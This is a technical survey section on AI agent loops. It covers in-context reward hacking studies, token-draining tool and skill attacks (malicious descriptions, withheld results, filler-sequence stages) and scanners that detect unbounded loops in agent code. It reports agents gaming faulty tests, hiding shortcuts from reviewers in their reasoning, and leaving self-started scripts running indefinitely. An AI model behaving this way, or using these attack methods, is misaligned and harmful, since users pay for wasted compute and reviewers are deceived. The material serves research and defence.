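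An agent may struggle to recognise even a direct loop if it doesn't identify its own messages correctly. In another experiment by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher asked Ash to compare notes with Flux. Flux received its own Discord posts labelled with its user ID and took them for messages from a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code publicly to compare with the supposed copy. Ash correctly diagnosed the mistake but did not intervene. After about six minutes, Flux worked out what was happening and ended the conversation.

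The same researchers also tried to create a loop through a file. They first asked Ash to keep checking for recently modified files until nothing had changed. Ash found one changed file, kept checking at increasing intervals for about three minutes, and stopped once that condition was met.

They then asked Ash to write the time of its latest check into a file and monitor that same file for staleness, so that every check would change what the agent was checking. Ash avoided an endless conversation by writing two background scripts that looped forever, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash said that this would waste resources and create processes that would be hard to stop later. It left the existing scripts running and offered to build a more scalable version.

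Once the scripts were running, they needed no model calls, so even a limit on the agent's total tokens wouldn't have affected them. Someone had to find the processes and stop them. The harness could have set a maximum lifetime for any process the agent started.

A timer can also create a loop. By default, OpenClaw starts a run every 30 minutes and tells the agent to follow a checklist in a file called `HEARTBEAT.md`. The agent can edit that file, so each run can leave instructions for the next. Shapira and colleagues expected agents to use this to work towards long-term goals, but the agents rarely did, and tended to ask people for detailed instructions instead. Bugs in the scheduler may explain part of this, since scheduled tasks often failed to run, but the researchers saw no unprompted use of the method after an update either.

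### Feedback that improves the wrong thing

In the ticket example, each pass does roughly the same thing, but a loop through the outside world can also change the agent's behaviour, because the agent reads the effects of each attempt before making the next. If a numerical measure guides those attempts, the agent may improve the number while making something else worse.

Researchers call this in-context reward hacking. In ordinary reward hacking, training adjusts a model to score well on an imperfect measure of what its developers want. In the in-context version, the model's weights don't change, and its behavior shifts only because of feedback it reads during use.

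In 2024 Alexander Pan and colleagues had a model repeatedly rewrite tweets to get more engagement, with simulated people providing the feedback. Engagement went up, but so did the tweets' toxicity. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), a paper by a different group, describes this as a negative side effect, because toxicity was not part of the measure the model was optimizing. A social media agent with tools for posting and for reading its statistics could do the same without anyone programming the loop.

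Jane Pan and colleagues asked whether feedback could also harm the quality it was supposed to measure. They used 23 college application essays and had one copy of a model act as author and another as judge. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, the author rewrote the essay, and the process repeated five times. Human readers scored the essays using the same written criteria, without seeing the earlier versions or the judge's comments.

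With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, and the human scores fell in the last round. When the researchers had the same model score each essay separately, without the conversation history, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap therefore required the repeated exchange, and the way the model rates essays can't fully explain it.

The amount of history each role could read also mattered. A gap appeared when the author and the judge could both read the same number of earlier rounds, and it grew when that number rose from one to three. When one role could read more rounds than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The researchers suggest that a shared history leads both copies of the model to misread the criteria in the same way. This is a reason for developers to give a judging agent a different history from the agent it judges, although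 the result comes from a single task and two models that are now old.

GPT-4 showed a smaller gap than GPT-3.5, and its human scores were rising again by the end, but later studies have found the problem in newer models. *Honesty to Subterfuge* reports that GPT-4o, o1-preview and their smaller versions could, without special training, game a task's specification after repeatedly reflecting on their attempts.

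*COBALT* (2026) tested a loop closer to everyday agent work, in which a model writes code, receives test results and revises the code. Some of the tests were deliberately wrong, and the model could change its code but not the tests. Even the latest models often changed their programs to satisfy the faulty tests. Adding such tests to the training data reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it.

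That result complicates the earlier example of the coding agent fixing a failing test. If the test is wrong, each round can move the code further from what the user wanted. Because the agent makes measurable progress and stops when the test passes, a detector for lack of progress would not flag the loop. A limit on rounds may not help either, since five rounds were enough to lower the quality of the essays.

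The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes such behaviour partly to systems that check only the final state and leave the earlier steps unconstrained. In the tweet experiment, measuring toxicity as well as engagement would have exposed the problem. But the developer has to anticipate the side effect, and once the model receives the new measure as feedback, it can learn to satisfy that measure too.

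Loops between agents may spread these shortcuts. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (October 2026) studies how shortcuts pass from one coding agent to another. In its experiments, agents submitted code that contained a shortcut, but their written reasoning left it out or presented it as legitimate. An agent or person who reviews only the reasoning could therefore approve the code and pass the shortcut on, so reviewers need to examine the code itself.

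## Early 2026: registered tools that induce loops

A model reads a tool's description before calling it and the tool's result afterwards, so whoever writes this text can suggest what the model should call next. If the suggestions lead back to a tool that has already run, they create a cycle, even when the handlers are trivial and the dispatcher works correctly. In early 2026, researchers began building such tools to find out how much the tools could make an agent spend.

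### Loops that ruined the task

Zhang, Tan and colleagues had already attacked agents by making them repeat themselves in *Breaking Agents* (2024). They called the attack malfunction amplification because agents sometimes got stuck without it, and the attack made this happen more often. They ended the user's request with a sentence telling the agent to drop the task and repeat its last action many times. An agent that obeyed continued until it reached its iteration limit.

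The 144 test cases covered more than 300 simulated tools, and a second language model generated a plausible result for each call. The attack raised the failure rate from 15.3 to 59.4 percent for agents built on GPT-3.5-Turbo, from 9.1 to 32.1 percent for GPT-4, and from 10.5 to 88.1 percent for Claude-2. The agents judged their own success, but *Breaking Agents* (2025), the conference version, checked a sample of these verdicts by hand and found that only about 2 percent of those under attack were false positives.

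Agents with one set of tools and agents with two both failed 60 percent of their tasks under attack. Each registered tool adds possible paths, but the extra paths didn't make agents easier to trap in this test.

The location of the attacker's sentence mattered much more. Zhang and colleagues also built two working agents, one for Gmail and one for data files. The agents failed in 90 and 85 percent of cases when the sentence was in the user's request, but in 20 and 0 percent when it was in an email or data file that the agent read. An outside attacker seldom writes the user's request, so the lower figures are more relevant for most agents.

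An agent trapped this way produces no useful answer, so its user soon notices and may remove whatever caused the trouble. If the task still succeeds, the user has no obvious reason to complain, and the attacker can run up costs on every later request. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, state this newer aim as an optimization problem:

maximize E[C(τ)], subject to Pr[success] ≥ p_min

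Here τ is one run of the agent, C(τ) is the number of tokens the model writes during the run, and p_min is the lowest success rate the attacker will accept. Malfunction amplification did not require a minimum success rate.

### Fourteen tools that lead back to each other

Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, define a cycle as a path in which a tool's description or result induces the next call and which eventually returns to a tool the agent has already called. This excludes a coding agent that reruns a test after an edit, because the agent returns to the earlier tool as part of its task.

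They wrote 14 tools, spread over three servers:

- Three tools make the model repeat marker words and then call again with more of them.
- Five tools act as the stages of a review, from analysis to a final check. Each result names the next stage, and the last sends the model back to the start because a careful answer supposedly needs several passes.
- Six tools add side tasks, such as listing edge cases or giving historical background, and the last of them restarts the series.

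Each of these calls looks reasonable on its own, since people do ask for second passes and edge cases. The handlers do almost no work. The agent keeps going because every result contains a reason to make another call, and a model that follows each one never reaches a result with an instruction to answer the user. The tools only have to seem worth calling once, and don't have to impersonate a trusted tool as in shadowing.

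Lee and colleagues tested two agents. The first, a general-purpose ReAct-style agent, received 100 ordinary tools, newly sampled for each question, with or without the 14 added tools. The second, the coding assistant Qwen-Code, had 44 ordinary tools, including 31 from two widely used MCP servers. The researchers describe the added tools as a small fraction of the registry, but these tools made up 12 percent of it for the first agent and 24 percent for Qwen-Code.

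In Qwen-Code, the 14 tools multiplied average token use by 5.5 to 142.4, depending on the model. Average use rose from 273,500 tokens to 1.5 million with DeepSeek-V3.2, and from 45,900 to 6.5 million with MiniMax-M2.

The larger multiple depends heavily on the experiment's limits. Each session could last 1,000 turns, with up to 20 chained tool calls per turn, whereas the personal agents in PAST-Bench that had a listed limit were capped at 30 to 100 steps. MiniMax-M2 used about 8.1 million tokens and ran for about 3,000 seconds on each of five of the seven programming problems, and this uniformity suggests that some limit ended those runs. The multiple would have been smaller under a stricter limit and might have been larger under a looser one.

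The averages also don't show how much the increase in token use varied between problems. GLM-4.6 used 101.3 times as many tokens overall, but three of the seven problems account for 94 percent of its total, and on the other four its use rose by a factor of 7 to 12. MiniMax-M2's ratio of 142.4 was calculated by dividing one average by another. Averaging the seven separate ratios, as in the paper's formula, would give about 303.

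### Where accuracy held and where it collapsed

The general-purpose agent answered graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and wrote short programs for HumanEval. The table shows the results of adding the 14 tools to its registry.

| Model | GPQA tokens | GPQA accuracy | HumanEval tokens | HumanEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 2.7× | 73% → 65% | 2.8× | 20% → 18% |
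| MiniMax-M2 | 10.8× | 57% → 53% | 8.6× | 77% → 57% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 4.7× | 70% → 65% | 2.7× | 61% → 52% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 2.5× | 47% → 48% | 7.0× | 30% → 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.0× | 70% → 27% | 4.6× | 32% → 7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 10.8× | 59% → 54% | 14.6× | 41% → 9% |

On the science questions, five of the six models stayed within eight percentage points of their normal accuracy while using several times as many tokens. Someone who monitored only accuracy could easily miss the extra token use. On the programming tasks, three models' accuracy fell below 10 percent, a drop that people would soon notice.

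Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to how much checking a task involves. A science question often needs only one check, so the model can still give its original answer after being redirected. A program has to satisfy many tests, and each check is another point at which the tools can redirect the model. The agent may use up its budget before it finishes, or damage a correct program when forced to improve it.

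That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit every result. DeepSeek-V3.2 collapsed on the science questions too. On a mathematics competition, three models lost between 33 and 37 points, while GLM-4.7 rose from 40 to 60 percent. The normal HumanEval scores are strangely low for models of this generation, which suggests that the harness or the hundred unrelated tools already interfered with the agents' work. The size of the collapse may therefore depend as much on this setup as on programming.

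Adding ordinary tools usually didn't weaken the attack. Lee and colleagues also ran the agent with only the 14 malicious tools, and in most combinations of model and task it used no more tokens than with the full registry. GLM-4.7's token multiple on HumanEval rose from 7.6 with the malicious tools alone to 14.6 with the hundred ordinary ones added. The researchers suspect that ordinary calls between the malicious ones make the repetition less regular and harder for the model to notice, but they did not test this.

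### Why shorter reasoning did not help

NoWait, an existing technique for reducing deliberation, did not stop the attack. It prevents a model from writing 15 words that often introduce more deliberation, such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". With NoWait on, the 14 tools still increased token use by a factor of up to 15.4. Under attack on HumanEval, GLM-4.7 used 94.9 million tokens without NoWait and 93.4 million with it.

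NoWait shortens what the model writes at each step, but the tools add steps, and the harness resends the growing history with each call. In the earlier example, the model reads 2,775,000 tokens over a hundred calls. If it wrote more briefly, so that each step added 250 tokens instead of 500, the total would still be 1,537,500, about 37 times the total for ten calls at 250 tokens per step.

### A tool that withholds its result

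*Overthinking Loops* relies on the agent calling tools that the task doesn't need. Zhou and colleagues instead modified tools that the user's request required. They kept each tool's name and final result and changed only the surrounding text.

When the model calls such a tool, the server replies that the job is in progress and requests another call for the next stage. Each call must include a long filler sequence, which the server describes as part of the procedure. If the model abbreviates the sequence, the server returns an error and the model has to repeat that stage. After the last stage, the server returns the real result. The researchers refined the wording with an automated search that tried small edits and kept those that made runs longer.

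The attacker's server controls when this loop ends. The standard setting was six calls, which was enough because providers and operators usually limit the length of each response, and the limit resets with every call. The limit here was 16,384 tokens, so six responses could contain up to 98,304.

The test covered six models and 464 queries, each of which needed a single tool. Mistral Large had the largest relative increase, from an average of 87 tokens per query with the unmodified tools to 57,255 under attack, or 658 times as many. The smallest multiple was about 66. Mistral Large's ratio was the highest because it wrote so little with the unmodified tools. Its average under attack was the lowest of the twelve combinations of model and test set.

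Checking the final answer misses this attack because the agent still returns the same correct result it would have gotten from a benign tool, and all the waste occurs earlier. Zhou and colleagues also tested monitors that read the whole run. Two safety models flagged fewer than 3 percent of the attacked runs, since they screen for harmful content and a progress notice isn't harmful. Asking the agent's own model whether something was wrong did no better, because it classified the extra stages as part of the task. Counting tokens would have shown the problem immediately.

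The paper describes task success as close to normal, which is true of some models but not all. Llama 3.3 produced runs that were both long and correct for 96.2 percent of one test set, compared with a normal success rate of 98.1 percent. For a Llama model trained on DeepSeek's outputs, the figures on the other test set were 76.3 and 95.4 percent. That gap overstates how many tasks the attack ruined, because the 76.3 percent excludes runs in which the model ignored the extra stages and answered correctly, which count as failed attacks.

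The attacks also cut the throughput of other users' ordinary requests by about half when they ran on the same hardware as the attacked ones.

### A live agent finds shortcuts

Zhou and colleagues ran their agents in a simulator with canned tool results, and the models could produce the filler sequence only by writing it out. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested nearly the same scheme on a full installation of OpenClaw with commercial models and real bills. They packaged it as a skill, a set of written instructions with an accompanying script that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. The script required two, three or five stages before returning a harmless result.

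At the strongest setting, the skill required a sequence of 2,000 numbers at each of five stages, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote only 1,273 tokens in total. It began by writing out parts of the sequence, then used the command line available to the agents to run a short program that generated the numbers. DeepSeek V4 Flash used such a program almost from the start. When the researchers changed one number at each stage so that the agent couldn't reuse an old sequence, DeepSeek read the new number and updated its program.

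The attack still cost money, because every extra step made the model read its instructions and history again.

| Model | Ordinary request | Strongest setting | Input tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.02 | $0.29 | 16.4× | Correct |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.008 | $0.023 | 2.9× | Correct |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.19 | $1.01 | 5.1× | Not returned |

Across all settings, input tokens rose by a factor of 2.74 to 16.40. These multiples are far below the hundreds in the simulator, partly because Zhou and colleagues count the tokens a model writes, while Dong and colleagues found most of the increase in the tokens it reads. An ordinary OpenClaw request also already uses 13,000 to 61,000 input tokens, so the same number of added tokens produces a smaller multiple.

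Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the worst outcome for the user. At the strongest setting, it filled its context and the harness compressed the history. The run cost about five times as much as an ordinary request and ended without the expected result. A check of the final answer would catch this failure, but only after the money had been spent.

The multiples are rough. One successful Gemini run at the strongest setting used 8.89 times the input of its matched ordinary run, well below the median of 16.40. The paper always tested the parts of the scheme together, so it does not attribute the increase to any one of them. It does establish that a simulator without a command line exaggerates how much text a capable agent will write, and that the increase is smaller but still real once this text is removed.

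### Circular descriptions and agents that write code

Some newer agents write a program that calls several tools, run it in an isolated environment and read only the final output. This saves many model calls. In *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) found that these agents used fewer tokens, fewer turns and usually less time than ordinary ones, with similar results on most tasks.

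They then tested what happens when tool descriptions contradict each other. A database server offered one tool that opens a connection and another that refreshes the session. The description of the first told the agent always to call the second straight afterwards. But refreshing the session cancelled the connection, so the agent's next query was bound to fail:

1. The model writes a program that opens a connection, refreshes the session and runs the query.
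2. The query fails because the connection is no longer valid.
3. The harness gives the model the error and asks for a new program.
4. The model consults the same descriptions and writes another program with the same fault.

The agent kept regenerating its program and never ran the query. It looped because the harness requests another program after each error, and the model keeps following the documentation despite evidence that the documentation is wrong. None of the tools contains an instruction to repeat anything. A developer could accidentally cause the same loop by changing how sessions work and forgetting to update a tool's description.

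Felendler and colleagues report this for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and call the loop infinite. However, they describe a retry limit in the normal workflow and don't give its value or the number of attempts, so the safest reading is that the agents did not get out of the loop by themselves. The contradiction also trapped agents that call tools one at a time, but the researchers consider code-writing agents more vulnerable because a person has more chance to intervene when the calls are separate.

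### Open models and easy tasks

Lee and colleagues tested only models with downloadable weights, because deliberately causing loops on a commercial service might break its terms. Zhou and colleagues ran all six of their models on their own hardware. Neither paper establishes whether such tools also induce loops in the leading commercial models.

*SkillBloat* (2026) altered the skills of coding agents, including Codex with GPT-5.5, and its best attacks multiplied token use by 5.4 to 10.2 on average across four pairings of agent and model. The cost of one very simple task rose from $0.21 to $5.41. *LoopTrap* (2026) used injected text to make agents treat their work as unfinished. Across eight agents, it multiplied the number of steps by 3.57 on average and by 25 at most. Researchers selected or refined these attacks for their effect, so a carelessly written tool would probably have a smaller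 one.

The choice of tasks raises the ratios. Zhou and colleagues used queries that one tool call could answer. Lee and colleagues sampled ten programming problems and kept the seven that every model could solve without extra tools, partly because models sometimes looped on harder problems even without an attack. Easy tasks make the effect of the added tools easier to see, but they normally use few tokens, so the same number of extra tokens produces a larger ratio. On a task that normally takes two million tokens, an extra 57,000 would add only about 3%.

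The experiments give good evidence that tool text can keep many models, including recent commercial ones, calling tools. The evidence for increases in the hundreds is much narrower, because it comes from short tasks, a simulator or very permissive limits. Researchers built all of these tools themselves, so the results give no estimate of how many such tools exist in public registries.

### What a cap of 20 calls would leave

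A cap on tool calls is the simplest response to a loop, and its effect varies widely between these attacks. The effect is easiest to calculate in *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026), where an accurate but perpetually pending status report raised an agent's tool calls from five to its limit of 200.

| Attack | Tool calls reported | What a cap of 20 would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 200, against 5 normally | 4 times the normal number of calls |
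| Zhou and colleagues | 6 | The whole attack |
| Dong and colleagues | 2, 3 or 5 required stages, plus retries | Almost certainly the whole attack |
| Lee and colleagues | No count | Probably a few percent of the longest runs |
| Felendler and colleagues | No count | A failed task after at most 20 calls |
| Zhang and colleagues | As many as the iteration limit allowed | A failed task after at most 20 calls |

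The estimate for Lee and colleagues comes from the problem on which GLM-4.6 used the most tokens, 123.4 million. If no request exceeded 200,000 tokens, roughly the most that model accepts, the run needed at least 617 requests. With one call per request, a cap of 20 calls would allow 21 requests, including one for the final answer, and at most 4.2 million tokens. That is 3.4 percent of the original total, although it could still be 33 times the number of tokens the problem normally takes.

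The cap does not stop the withheld-result attack, which uses many tokens per call instead of making many calls. Mistral Large used 57,255 tokens over six calls, or about 9,500 per call. An attacker who knew about the cap could add stages, and at that rate the text would fill the 131,072-token context used in the tests after about 13 calls, before the agent reached 20. When Zhou and colleagues tried limits on calls and on tokens, the attack used most of the allowance. A limit on tokens or money at least covers both the number of calls and their size.

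When an agent writes code that calls tools, the harness also has to count each call as it reaches a tool. If it counts each program as one call instead, a cap of 20 allows 20 programs, and a single program can call a tool thousands of times in an ordinary loop.

A cap of 20 would also interrupt legitimate work. In the everyday coding sessions that Zhang and Cao collected for TokTier, a tenth of user instructions each led to at least 27 model calls, and most of those calls presumably requested a tool.

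## July 2026: unbounded loops found in published agent code

A tool can keep an agent running only as long as the agent's own program allows. In July 2026, Hou and colleagues searched published agent projects for loops that the program does not limit, a fault they call an infinite agentic loop. Their scanner, IAL-Scan, looks for these loops in source code without running the agent. Unlike SCAN-MCP, it looks only for paths that repeat.

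A loop counts as "unbounded" if it repeats a model call, a tool, an agent or a workflow, if run-time output decides whether it continues, and if no strong bound limits it. The term is stronger than this definition, since such a loop may still stop after one pass on almost every run.

### A loop that only the model can end

Hou and colleagues explain their method with code from Bisheng, an open-source platform for building AI applications. In outline, the code works like this:

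```python
finish_reason = None
while finish_reason is None or finish_reason == "tool_calls":
    response = self.llm.generate(messages)
    finish_reason = response.finish_reason
    if finish_reason == "tool_calls":
        messages.append(response.message)
        messages.append(run_tools(response.tool_calls))
```

The `finish_reason` field records why the model's response ended. The run ends only when the model responds without requesting a tool, as in the weather agent's loop.

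Sample web-search code for Kimi, the model service of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has the same loop condition and no cap. According to the documentation, the model should answer once it has the search results, but the code doesn't enforce this. In the sample output, one search adds 13,046 tokens to the conversation. The company also charges a fee for each search. If the model kept searching at that rate, the conversation would fill a context window of a million tokens after about 75 searches. By then the model would have processed about 37 million tokens of search results, because the program resends the earlier results with each request.

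### From source code to a graph

IAL-Scan works in five steps:

1. It extracts the relevant facts from the Python code, including model calls, tool dispatches, changes to stored state, exits and limits.
2. It turns these facts into a graph and adds the connections that agent frameworks create.
3. It finds the parts of the graph that can repeat.
4. It works out what decides whether each part continues, and whether a bound covers it.
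5. It gives the remaining candidates to a language model, which can remove false alarms but not add reports.

The second step matters because many agent loops contain no `while` and no function that calls itself. In LangGraph, a developer can write `add_edge("tools", "assistant")`, and the framework returns to the assistant after every tool run. In AutoGen, a group chat passes control from agent to agent. The OpenAI Agents SDK can turn an agent into a tool, which allows re-entry. IAL-Scan models eight frameworks and adds a connection for each of these features. If it can't determine where a call leads, it marks the target as unresolved and adds no precise connection.

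In the third step, the scanner looks for strongly connected components, which are groups of nodes, each as large as possible, in which every node can reach every other. In the Bisheng code, the loop, the model call and the growing message list belong to one component. The code after the loop is outside that component because the program never returns from there to the loop.

Searching for components is much faster than listing cycles. Twenty tools that can each follow any of the others form just one component but about 350 quadrillion cycles, even counting only cycles that visit no tool twice. IAL-Scan keeps a component only if an agent can reach it and its repetition involves agent activity, costly calls or growing state. It also tries to discard harmless loops, such as those that read a long list page by page.

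The scanner then classifies what controls the repetition: a fixed rule, the model, a tool, an exception or some outside state. In the Bisheng code, the model controls it, so IAL-Scan records the exit but doesn't count it as a bound. It finds no other limit, so it reports the loop.

### Whether a limit covers the loop

A program can contain a limit that does not bound a particular loop. NVIDIA's `ai-virtual-assistant`, a sample project for developers, calls its model inside a `while True` loop. If the model returns neither text nor a tool call, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output." and tries again, with no cap on retries.

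LangChain's *Build a Customer Support Bot*, an official LangGraph tutorial, has nearly the same loop and the same message. Its agent also has a larger cycle between the assistant and the tools. LangChain's *GRAPH RECURSION LIMIT* describes the limit that stops this larger cycle by counting steps through the graph. But the retries all happen inside the assistant node, within a single step, so they never add to the count. A reply to nirgi's *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?* on LangChain's forum says that in the JavaScript version, the setting belongs to the graph engine, not to the agent.

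A reader can check by hand whether the limit covers every loop by crossing out each operation that adds to the counter. Any cycle that remains can repeat without counting toward the limit. In the tutorial, crossing out the steps between nodes breaks the cycle through the tools but leaves the retry loop intact.

The danger of the retry loop depends on why the answers are empty. If each retry independently had a 50 percent chance of failing, ten in a row would fail about one time in a thousand. But a lasting cause, such as a fault at the model provider, could make every retry fail.

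A counter also doesn't limit a loop if each pass resets it, as happens with Strands Agents' counters. Hou and colleagues give the example of an evaluator that keeps sending work back to an inner agent, whose own turn limit starts over each time.

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) considers workflows in which a failed step can send work back to a finished step and restore the earlier step's used attempts. The paper notes that no general procedure can decide, for every system with such resets, whether it behaves correctly. If each step has its own repair allowance, two steps can keep repairing each other forever without either running out of repairs.

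Their solution is to build the workflow so that it must stop. The whole run shares one repair budget, R, and each step v has a maximum number of attempts, m_v. The total number of attempts is then at most

(R + 1) × Σ m_v

An operator can calculate the maximum number of attempts before starting. With three steps, four attempts per step and two repairs, it is 3 × 4 × (1 + 2) = 36. The proof is useful only if the program enforces these limits. When Bhardwaj and colleagues checked their own work, they found six cases where a bound was declared but not enforced anywhere.

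### What the search found

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 Python projects from GitHub, totaling 33.4 million lines of code. Each project used one of the eight frameworks and had at least one star, which users give to mark interest. They left out tutorials and the frameworks themselves.

The code analysis produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. GPT-5.5 reduced these to 74 reports. Two researchers independently read the code for each report, and the team confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects.

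| What repeats without a bound | Failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries after an error or rejected output | 17 | 10 |
| Tool calls | 16 | 11 |
| Conversation between agents | 14 | 13 |
| A workflow | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that lead back to an agent | 7 | 2 |
| Runs restarted by a runner, delegation or evaluator | 5 | 4 |

The seven message failures came from only two projects, so the number of projects is a better measure of how widespread a pattern is. Conversations between agents are the most widespread pattern by that count.

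One of the retry failures is in LiteRAG, where a planner calls a model repeatedly until it returns a plan that can be parsed. The code ignores parser errors and tries again. If a parsed plan fails a later check, the code sets `success` back to `False` and calls the model again. The loop could run indefinitely if the model keeps producing plans of the wrong kind.

Hou and colleagues expect 65 of the 68 failures to run up model costs and 19 to fill the model's context. They judged these effects from the code, since they could confirm a failure without making the loop run away. LangGraph and AutoGen account for 45 of the failures, but this may only reflect how many projects use them.

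The paper lists "missing strong bound" as a root cause of all 68 confirmed failures, necessarily so because the reviewers confirmed a failure only if it had no strong bound. The other labels, which can overlap, are more informative. In 28 cases a tool's outcome controlled the retries, and in 26 the model decided when to stop.

### Why 0.7 percent is not a failure rate

The 47 affected projects make up 0.7 percent of the sample. Some of the others may also contain such loops, because IAL-Scan covers only Python and eight frameworks and can find a loop only if its structure is visible in the code.

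IAL-Scan also misses some loops within that range. Hou and colleagues compared it with two other methods, described below, and reviewed 239 places that only those methods had flagged. Seven were real failures. If it missed no others, IAL-Scan found 68 of 75, or 91 percent. But the comparison covered only the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had found a candidate. Nobody checked the other 6,285 this way, so the true share could be much lower.

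The language model in the last step adds another uncertainty because it didn't always remove the same candidates, even though the code analysis found the same 340 every time. The table shows three runs of the full scanner and five runs with one part switched off.

| Version of the scanner | Candidates | Reports | Confirmed failures included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, original run | 340 | 74 | 68 |
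| Full, second run | 340 | 73 | 64 |
| Full, third run | 340 | 70 | 60 |
| No framework models | 910 | 276 | 61 |
| No check for agent activity | 1,453 | 87 | 62 |
| No check of bounds | 365 | 70 | 60 |
| No filter for harmless loops | 696 | 103 | 62 |
| No language model | 340 | 340 | 68 |

The comparison favors the original run, because all 68 confirmed failures come from its reports. The second run made nine reports outside that set. At most six of these can be repeats of the original run's false alarms, so at least three were candidates the model had discarded the first time. By the same reasoning, the third run reported at least four such candidates. Some of these could be real failures, but Hou and colleagues don't mention reviewing them as a group.

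The variation also makes some of the comparisons hard to interpret. Without the check of bounds, the scanner made 70 reports and found 60 of the failures, the same as the full scanner did on its third run. The drop from 68 to 60 is therefore weak evidence that the check helps find failures. The check also removes surprisingly few candidates, reducing them from 365 to 340. The language model apparently recognises many of the bounds itself. The framework models make a clearer difference, since without them the scanner raises 215 false alarms instead of 6.

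The choice of language model affects the results even more. Given the same candidates, GPT-5.4-mini kept 136 and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 131, but these included only 41 and 47 of the confirmed failures, respectively. A team using IAL-Scan to protect a product would benefit from running the last step several times or having people review all the candidates. There were 340 candidates in 264 projects, so a full review would average a little over one per project.

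### Could a coding agent do the same job?

Hou and colleagues gave the same 264 projects to Codex, also running GPT-5.5, and asked it to find unbounded loops. Codex raised 140 alerts and found 50 of the 68 failures. It used an average of 141,900 tokens per project, about 34 times as many as IAL-Scan. A simpler method, which sent files to GPT-5.5 one at a time, raised 183 alerts and found 23 failures.

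Codex had only three minutes per project and ran out of time or hit an error on 75 of them. The simpler method received at most 80 files per project and 3,000 characters per file, so it could not detect loops past that point in a longer file. The test is good evidence that IAL-Scan is cheaper, but weaker evidence of what a coding agent could find with an hour per project. Because the list of 68 came from IAL-Scan, the other methods also got no credit for finding failures that IAL-Scan had missed.

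### Limits in another file

All six of IAL-Scan's false alarms were real loops, but each had a limit. In one, the limit was a framework's default of three iterations. In two others, a step limit or counter was outside the loop's body. To recognize such a limit, a scanner has to find it, work out its value and connect it to the right loop.

In *λ_A*, Liu (2026) used a checker to look for stopping mechanisms in 835 agent configurations from GitHub. Developers often write such configurations in YAML. In 88 of them, the checker found neither a tool for ending the run nor any other stopping mechanism. Another 95 had only a step cap, and 300 relied on their framework to stop them.

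In a sample of 50 errors reported by the checker, 27 were real, a precision of 54 percent. In the other 23 cases, the supposedly missing item was in the Python code or an environment variable. When the checker also read the Python code, it dropped 22 of these false alarms, which raised precision to 96 percent. These figures also cover other errors, such as missing prompts, so they don't measure how well the checker finds loops. They do show that a developer should give a scanner the whole project.

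Liu also proves that a loop capped at n steps ends after at most n passes. The proof assumes that every model call and tool call finishes. The `research` tool can start another copy of itself, which breaks that assumption, so the cap on the outer loop does not limit the time spent inside one call.

### Checking the workflow graph instead

In some frameworks, developers define an agent as an explicit graph of steps. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts this graph from LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen or Google's Agent Development Kit and applies six checks to it. The check most relevant to loops, reverse reachability, starts at the exits and follows the connections backwards, marking every step that can lead to an exit. If the agent can reach an unmarked step, it can enter a part of the graph with no way out.

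The study found a brainstorming workflow in which agents took turns forever. It was one of 18 workflows that the researchers wrote themselves, deliberately including common defects. Five of the 18 had structural defects, which shows that the checks work on such cases but not how common such defects are.

The check only confirms that a way out exists, and the agent may never take it. The LangGraph tutorial passes because the assistant can always move to the end instead of calling another tool. Agentproof would also miss the tutorial's retry loop because it treats the assistant as a single node.

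The opposite mistake is also possible, because Agentproof's graph records steps, connections and tools but has no place for a turn limit. A conversation that stops after ten turns could look the same as one that never stops.

Agentproof can also check rules about the order of steps. For example, a rule can let an agent repeat a cycle but require a person's review between one payment and the next. Agentproof converts each rule into a small automaton, a machine that changes state as events occur, and explores every combination of graph step and automaton state. IAL-Scan doesn't check rules of this kind.

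Developers have to word such rules carefully. One of the sample policies, `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, requires an approval after each deployment, but Agentproof detects a violation only if a second deployment occurs before the approval, so a single deployment that nobody approves would pass. A separate check can verify that every path to a sensitive tool goes through a human step. For LangGraph, however, Agentproof identifies human steps by the word "human" in their names, so it could misclassify a step called `manager_approval` as a model call.

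Xavier and colleagues prove that if Agentproof finds no violation of an ordering rule, no path through the graph violates it. The guarantee holds for the program only if the extracted graph matches it and doesn't change during the run. Agentproof also includes paths that the program's conditions rule out, so some of its warnings will be false. If a model can choose freely among all its tools, the graph allows every order, and the check can only warn that the model might break the rule.

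| Situation | IAL-Scan | Agentproof |
|---|---|---|
| Agents take turns with no exit and no limit | Should report it | Reports it |
| Agents take turns and stop at a limit | Accepts it if it finds the limit | May report it |
| A workflow can exit, but only if the model chooses to | Reports it if it finds no bound | Accepts it |
| Retries repeat inside one step | Can report it | Can't see it |
| A sensitive tool runs without human approval | Doesn't check | Can report it |
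| An agent's comment on a ticket starts the agent again | Can't see the full loop | Can't see the full loop |

In the last case, the source code does not contain the complete cycle. The connection from `add_comment` back to the agent runs through the company's ticket system, and a developer may have set it up on a settings page outside the project. Tools from MCP servers pose a similar problem, because the agent receives their definitions only when it runs. The 14 tools that led agents in circles would appear in neither graph. A scanner could still detect whether the agent's main loop has a limit, but not how much of that limit the tools would use.

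## October and November 2026: why models repeat tool calls

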